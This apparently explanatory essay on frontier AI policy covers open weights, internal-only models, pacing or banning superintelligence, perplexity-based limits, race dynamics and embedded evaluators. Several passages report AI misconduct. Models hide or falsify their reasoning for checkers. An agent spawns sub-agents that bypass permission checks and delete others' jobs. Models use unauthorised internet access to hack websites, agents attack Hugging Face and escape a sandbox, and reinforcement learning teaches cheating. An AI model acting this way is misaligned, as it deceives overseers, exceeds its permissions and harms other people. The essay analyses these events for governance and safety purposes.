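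Small increases in risk can still add up to a large one. Suppose every company may release a model that makes a successful attack no more than 5% more likely than it would be with the tools already available. After 30 releases, the attack could be 4.3 times as likely (1.05³⁰), even though every company followed the rule. OpenAI's framework partly avoids this. Its high threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so later models don't change the baseline.

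Companies can also use each other's releases to justify their own. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance per year if neither of two companies releases a new model, and a 2% chance if either or both do. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk, given that the other will go ahead, even though the two releases together double the risk.

Anthropic estimates both the risk its own models add and the risk society would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If the society-wide risk is high but Anthropic justifies going ahead because its own models add little, it must describe its rivals' models, explain the benefits and report what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. These requirements make Anthropic's justification visible, but they don't stop the total risk from all developers from growing.

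The same reasoning applies to benefits. If a rival's model gives weapon-makers the same help, it probably also gives drug researchers most of the same help, so the release adds little risk and little benefit. A company that counts only the risk no other model poses can't fairly count all the medical advances its model might bring.

### Releasing a model's weights

Marginal risk matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw one after learning it is dangerous. Openness also has considerable benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, researchers can study how it works, and companies can adapt it cheaply. No company or government can suddenly cut off its users, the way Anthropic's foreign customers were cut off in June 2026.

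But users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023, researchers undid the refusal training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without damaging its other abilities. Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to retrain them on the missing material. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, and an AI agent with a search engine could supply it.

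Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested for the worst case by training gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability threshold. It was only slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, which OpenAI took as a reason to go ahead with the release. This is a much better test than measuring how often the original model refuses, because it accounts for what an attacker would do to the model, though it can't account for methods that nobody has invented yet.

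Companies also judge new models against the help attackers can already get, and an open release permanently raises that level. If a company withdraws a closed model, by contrast, its rivals can no longer point to it as a tool attackers already have.

Offering the model as a closed service first is therefore often worthwhile. Suppose opening a model would bring $15 billion in benefits, but there is a 2% chance that it makes possible an attack costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the developer should not release it. Now suppose six months of closed use would reduce the benefits by $3 billion but have a 50% chance of revealing the danger if it exists. The developer would then open the model in 99% of cases, with an expected benefit of about $11.9 billion and an expected loss of $10 billion, which makes release slightly better than not releasing. The delay helps less if another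 developer is about to open a similar model, and not at all if nobody looks for the danger during it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some models may never reach the public in any form. The journalist Madison Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. In tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people checking them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

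The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of employees agree with them. Worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But their fears are consistent with what the companies themselves have disclosed, including the Hugging Face attack. Staff also have little obvious reason to exaggerate problems that could delay their employers' products.

One proposal is for developers to keep their strongest models in-house and sell or publish what the models produce. This would preserve some of the benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and anyone can use the proof without access to the model. A company could offer new drug candidates in the same way. However, it would choose which diseases to work on, and outside researchers couldn't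 use the model to follow up their own ideas.

Withholding a model from release would not remove the danger from the AI itself. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2, which its staff use heavily and which it has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test built from Anthropic's own past research problems, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

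Anthropic's controls have already failed more than once. An employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which worked without the usual permission checks, and somebody noticed only because it deleted other people's computing jobs. In a separate set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this in a review it began after the events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also does not count theft by foreign governments among the attacks its current security must withstand, though a government might try hard to steal a model like Model 2.

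Safety frameworks are only beginning to cover internal use. Anthropic now reviews a model before using it internally, and it first tried Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls. But this review is much shorter than the one before a public release, and it relies mostly on tests of unfinished versions of the model. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should come before wide internal use. That would delay the company's own research, but if a model will never be released, this review would be the last chance to stop it.

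## Should frontier development be slowed or stopped?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but the companies did not pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought the letter was too vague about where a pause would help, while Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite halt.

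By the summer of 2026, many of the people who build frontier models wanted at least the option of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, though they did not call for one yet.

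In a September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. They endorsed pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without halting progress. Others want to pause development until developers can show that stronger models are safe, or to ban superintelligence by law, and some still want no limit.

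### The case for full speed

Delay can also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Bostrom responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, most of us within a few decades. If frontier AI would cut annual deaths by 10%, a one-year delay would lead to 6.2 million more deaths. Slowing development has the same effect as pausing it, since halving the speed of progress for two years leaves the frontier a year behind where it would have been.

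Slowing down could also concentrate power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits but concedes that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among today's leaders to slow down might protect them from newcomers. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argues that a slowdown would also let foreign adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

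These are good reasons to keep any slowdown short and to watch who benefits from it. They don't show that full speed is best, because that depends on how much risk the extra time would remove. Some of the benefits don't depend on faster frontier development, since hospitals, weather services and car makers have yet to make full use of existing AI. The executives calling for a slowdown also stand to lose a lot of money from it, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss. They may have other motives, though. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

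### Would extra time help more now than in 2023?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cheating. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment succeeds and fails. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

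Amodei changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar but more capable group of agents could use a lasting network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

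The attack supports what he says about alignment research, since OpenAI learned from it how its own training had gone wrong. Bostrom's argument for pausing late relies on the same idea.

Amodei is less convincing about the other steps people could have taken in 2023. The open letter also called for outside audits, tracking of large computing clusters and public money for safety research. None of these requires a powerful model, yet three years later, according to the employees' statement, the world still lacked the tools to slow AI deliberately. Governments could have started building those tools in 2023 without stopping anyone's training, and their failure to do so was a bigger mistake than not pausing.

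Amodei doesn't say how much he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk, but we can calculate how large the reduction would need to be to offset the deaths caused by delay. If each year of delay leads to 6.2 million deaths, two years lead to 12.4 million, which equals the expected deaths from 0.155 percentage points of extinction risk. If the extra time halved the risk, the delay would prevent more deaths among people alive today than it caused whenever the starting risk was above 0.31%. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the starting risk would have to be above 1.55%. Giving any weight to future generations would lower both thresholds.

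Halving the risk from models a little stronger than today's seems plausible, because developers can already see many of the faults they would need to fix. Halving the risk from superintelligence is much less certain. A fix that works on today's agents may fail on a far more capable system, and models that recognise tests can appear fixed when they are not. The reduction in risk also depends on companies spending the extra time on safety rather than on better ways to train the next model.

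### Is AI progress speeding up?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model does this. Suppose a model predicts a three-word phrase one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.92 for the better one.

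In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) estimates from these data that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At the earlier rate, one year of recent progress would have taken about seven years.

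Amodei attributes the faster progress of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors, but the forum writer gw offers a simpler explanation for the OpenAI data in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, using the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. This catch-up would happen only once. The data fit this account well, since OpenAI's pretraining scores barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

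Another forum writer, nostalgebraist, doubts the popular view that AI coding agents caused a different speed-up, this one at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) uses an index of what finished models can do. Anthropic's progress on it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, but OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents weren't much use then, so it would be odd for OpenAI to have had such a similar speed-up if agents were the cause of Anthropic's. Anthropic may just have adopted the same training methods later.

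The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Two broader measures of capability show no matching break in the trend. METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

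Pretraining has probably sped up sharply at OpenAI, but the data don't show that AI is responsible. The cause matters for policy because a one-off catch-up will fade by itself, while a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would leave less time for safety work with each new generation of models. Governments can find out which it is by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does. They should prepare to slow development before they have the answer, because if there is a feedback loop, the answer might come too late to act on.

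### How could anyone measure a limit?

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, but a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future. Such limits require a way to measure AI ability. As a shared measure, they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

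OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the technical case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that later techniques mostly harness that intelligence. Prediction is equivalent to compression. In the example above, a computer could store the three words in 6 bits using the weaker model (2⁶ = 64) and in 4 bits using the better one. A single number that tracks the source of a model's abilities would be more useful than benchmarks, which models soon outgrow.

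Altman and Brockman propose log-perplexity as the measure of capability for setting limits on AI development. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be, what test safeguards must pass, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Under a more specific rule, companies could agree not to train a model with a log-perplexity below a set level until outside testers could catch 95% of the sabotage attempts they had planted among an AI agent's actions.

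Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing his own company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be. But Kaplan thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out much of what makes models capable and companies could game it. Such a limit would also, in his view, push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward it for good results.

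OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

The push towards reinforcement learning would also be dangerous, because developers who reward results can accidentally teach agents to cheat. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore lead to models that are just as capable but worse aligned.

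Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and each company splits text differently. If the three words in the example were split into six tokens, the same probability of 1/64 would give a perplexity of 2 rather than 4, even though the model predicted no better. Regulators could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character on the same secret texts. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that differences in training data and methods also affect the scores. He still considers perplexity highly useful for tracking one company's models over time. He also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit that looks cautious might therefore already allow something dangerous.

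Any single measure can go out of date. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing rules that assumed stronger AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as progress in pretraining seemed to be stalling and companies were turning to models that reason for longer. A year later, pretraining was advancing rapidly again. A workable limit would combine perplexity with tests of finished models, and would apply as soon as a model crossed either threshold. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much AI contributes to building new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Those two measures are more closely related to the danger that pacing is supposed to prevent.

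### Is pacing too weak?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both already slowed down a little. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, by its own account "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (an isolated software environment). Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

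These steps weaken Sacks's charge that the companies would do nothing on their own, but they are small compared with the year or two that Amodei wants, since it would take 26 waits of 14 days to make one year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore asks for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because of the benefits, the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, and his belief that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

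Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. Amodei's strategy assumes that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks that even the best current practice is "still woefully inadequate" for what is coming. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good example will start a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic also encourages everyone to race to superintelligence. He adds that it could set much the same example from second place, and Amodei concedes that the approach works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

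People who share this view can make a strong case for a pause until developers show that their next models are safe. Drug companies likewise have to prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and training even stronger ones adds to that unsolved problem.

Much of the evidence about a stronger model's safety can come only from building it, so a total halt could leave developers unable to meet the condition for ending the halt. A better pause would let them train slightly stronger models in secure, closely watched conditions, and go further only if those models passed safety tests. This is close to what Altman and Brockman propose, except that under voluntary pacing the developer decides whether its own safety case is good enough, while under a pause it must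 stop until it has made that case to someone else. If a government enforced the limits and independent experts judged the safeguards, pacing would amount to a series of short pauses, and most of Mowshowitz's objection would no longer apply.

### The case for banning superintelligence

People learned to make aircraft safe by investigating crashes. Supporters of a ban think this won't work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure could leave nobody able to correct it. If no known method can align such a system, it makes no difference whether a careful company or a careless one builds it first.

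Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty of unlimited duration. As Bostrom describes it, the treaty would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. A ban on large computing clusters alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 after five years. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

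The argument for an indefinite ban depends on disaster being almost certain. If the risk were 95% and would fall only after decades of work, a ban would be right even on many views that count only people alive today. But if the risk were 5% and fell by a fifth each year, an indefinite ban would still be giving up enormous benefits after most of the danger had gone. Experts' estimates cover this whole range and more, so nobody has good grounds for the confidence that an indefinite ban requires.

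The October 2025 statement asks for less. Its signatories, who include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, would lift the prohibition once the public supports superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Supporting the statement requires only the belief that nobody can show superintelligence is safe today, which even Anthropic's safety researchers accept. The prohibition would leave people free to use existing models. In September 2026, Alex Sobel brought the idea to the British Parliament in a bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought it to the US Congress in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

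Under a ban of this kind, developers need to know where the limit is before they cross it. AI can already prove famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, yet it still fails at most of the freelance projects on one test. Nobody can say at what point such an uneven system becomes superintelligent. The condition for lifting the ban is also vague. Scientists' estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, so they are unlikely to agree soon that superintelligence is safe. Lawmakers could solve both problems, and make the law much easier to apply, by banning specific abilities, such as carrying out AI research without people, and setting specific tests for lifting the ban on each.

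### How a pause can fail

A badly designed slowdown can be worse than none. Even Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who signed the employees' statement, warned in his comment on it that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The table shows those that matter most for choosing between a pause and pacing.

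| How a pause can fail | Would pacing avoid it? |
|---|---|
| It comes too early, and people refuse a later one | Mostly, if the limits depend on what models can do |
| Work moves to less careful companies or countries | No, though developers have less reason to move |
| Military projects get an exemption | No, unless the limits cover them too |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI then leaps ahead | Partly |
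| A temporary halt becomes permanent | Partly, since work continues below the limit |
| Rules add paperwork without reducing the danger | No, and a poor measure makes this more likely |
| Enforcement gives governments too much power | Partly, since someone must still monitor training |
| People wait longer for AI that could protect them | Partly, since defensive uses keep improving |

The leap after a pause could be large. Suppose better chips and algorithms normally multiply a model's effective computing power by nine each year. If companies stopped training for two years while everything else continued, their next models could use 81 times as much as their last ones, and people would have had no chance to learn from the models in between. If pacing instead allowed a threefold increase each year, effective computing power would grow ninefold over two years, and lifting the limit would allow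 another ninefold jump. A government could shrink either jump by raising the limit in steps.

A military exemption would be more dangerous, because it could move the most capable AI into secret programmes, where there is less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. Slowing development would not by itself prevent this. Limits that apply only to models on sale would miss both these programmes and the companies' own internal models. Any law should therefore cover training and internal use, whoever the customer is.

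Bostrom also worries that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the public may ignore the next warning. Amodei has taken this risk by naming a period of 6 to 12 months for a possible takeover of the internet. If no takeover has happened by September 2027, critics will say he was wrong, even if better safeguards prevented it. Warnings would be more credible if the people making them also published predictions of earlier signs, such as how often agents will break out of their test environments, so that others could check whether the danger was growing or shrinking.

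## What could hold competing developers and countries to the same limits?

The executives who endorsed pacing in September 2026 have slowed their own companies only a little, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Each developer has to outpace the others to earn a profit on that money.

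### Why rivals take more risk than they want

Imagine two developers competing for $100 billion in profit. Each can test its models carefully or cut corners. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one cuts corners, it takes $80 billion and leaves $20 billion for the other. Each developer that cuts corners adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would leave both with nothing. The table shows their average profits in billions of dollars.

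| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 18, B 72 |
| **A cuts corners** | A 72, B 18 | A 40, B 40 |

A earns more by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore cut corners, and each earns $40 billion, which is $10 billion less than if both had been careful. The chance of disaster is 20%, and the table doesn't include the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

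A secure lead changes A's choice. Suppose A would take $80 billion while being careful and $85 billion by cutting corners. With a 10% risk of disaster, the $85 billion is worth $76.5 billion on average, so A does better by being careful. If B can't catch up even by cutting corners, doing so would only put its own $20 billion at risk.

If neither developer has a lead, each could promise to be careful as long as the other is. B earns $72 billion if it breaks its promise and A never notices, but only $40 billion if A finds out in time and cuts corners too. B does better by keeping its promise if A has more than about a 69% chance of catching it. A regulator could also make cheating unprofitable with a fine of more than $22 billion, or more than $44 billion if it catches only half of violations.

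*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each development team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

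Suppose all the teams can see that the leader's capability is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by lowering its safety to just under s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team has no reason to rush as long as the second value is at least as high as the first, so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would cut that chance to 20%.

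More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In a model where capabilities range from 0 to 1, each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Knowing more about rivals can also increase the danger. When the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Developers who want to reassure one another should therefore share evidence of their restraint and as little as possible about their technical progress.

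These percentages aren't forecasts for real companies, because the model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that every precaution slows a team down. Real developers compete again with each new AI system, so they can respond to a rival that broke its word last time, and some safety work improves their products. But the model explains why executives who sincerely fear a disaster may still rush development.

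### What existing rules require

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The table compares the accord with the main laws and with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9.

| Instrument | What it requires | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
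|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditors appointed by each company | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers | State officials | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessments, testing, security and incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or an order to withdraw the model |
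| Liability law | Reasonable care, and in some cases a product without defects | Courts, after someone has suffered harm | Compensation for victims |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | The signatories themselves | No legal penalty |

The accord creates no new legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories had already adopted several of its measures (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), and OpenAI's controls had not stopped its agents from reaching Hugging Face. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its main value may be political, since six rivals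 have now accepted outside auditors in principle and would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The maximum fine is tiny compared with the $22 billion in the example. SB 53 probably does more by giving officials early reports and protecting employees who speak up.

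The EU can impose much larger penalties. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in turnover, and losing access to the European market could cost far more. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, but the Act applies to Meta anyway. The bigger gap is that the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not reach one that an American company uses only internally. SB 53 at least requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use.

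Trump and others also expect the threat of lawsuits to keep companies careful. This can work for ordinary harms, such as a break-in at another company, if the victims can prove who caused the damage. It works less well for a catastrophe. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $100 billion, but a company worth $2 trillion can lose at most $2 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $20 billion. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because insurers would have a reason to inspect the company beforehand, but no insurer could cover the largest disasters.

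None of these instruments sets a common limit on how capable or risky a model may be. The Paris Call also lacks deadlines, and The Next Web reported that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anyone enforcing a common limit would need to know what happens inside a developer long before it releases a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier. Such tests also can't show whether a company monitors all its internal agents. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to provide such evaluators, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but the attack supports its argument.

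Amodei takes bank supervision as his model. US regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year, and these examiners can demand documents and order a bank to fix a problem. Supervision can still fail, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Examiners had found many of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them in time. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

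Anthropic began working on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), there are six evaluators, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

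Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

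METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that METR's need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgements, including which redactions to challenge. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research.

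Secrecy may be harder to fix than a lack of independence. METR also investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. This is some of the most important evidence for pacing, but outsiders can't check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

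A committee of British MPs wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report and accepting that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing the details could speed up the race. Bank examiners also keep their findings confidential, but they work for a public authority that reads everything and can act on it. Evaluators of AI companies could keep their findings confidential too if a government agency chose them, received their full reports and had the power to stop a training run. If a levy on all large developers funded the evaluators, no developer would need to pay its own. Even at Anthropic's entry-level pay of about $400,000, a hundred evaluators would cost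 $40 million a year, a small sum for this industry.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

A US law can't bind Chinese developers. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the world would face the same dangerous technology a little later, and a government with few checks on its power would control it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar article with the same title as the employees' statement, quotes Trump telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Amodei wants to slow down, but he also thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

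He and others reply that a country can use part of its lead to work on safety. For example, if the US were eight months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, American developers could work at half speed for 16 months before China caught up. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore favours extending the US lead to allow more time for managing the risks.

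But even if China were years behind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are so close together that each would lose its place by slowing down alone. The US can therefore use its lead over China for safety only if a rule binds all its developers. That lead is also too short for the year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slows down too or falls further behind.

Export controls are meant to make China fall further behind. Anthropic credits them with protecting democracies' large lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security at the company, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most important factor the United States can control in whether China catches up.

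In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such controls affect safety through both the lead and the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise enmity to 0.6, safety is still 0.5. China's reaction to Amodei's September essay shows that increased enmity is a real concern. Its government dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had made a similar criticism of an earlier essay, which presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies.

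The US should probably keep the controls for now, since dropping them would shorten its lead without getting any promise in return. It could later offer to relax some of them in exchange for inspections.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on a smaller scale. Amodei praises the White House for taking steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If runaway agents from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick call could keep officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Using a hotline requires little trust, though it doesn't limit what either side builds. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing US–China talks on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

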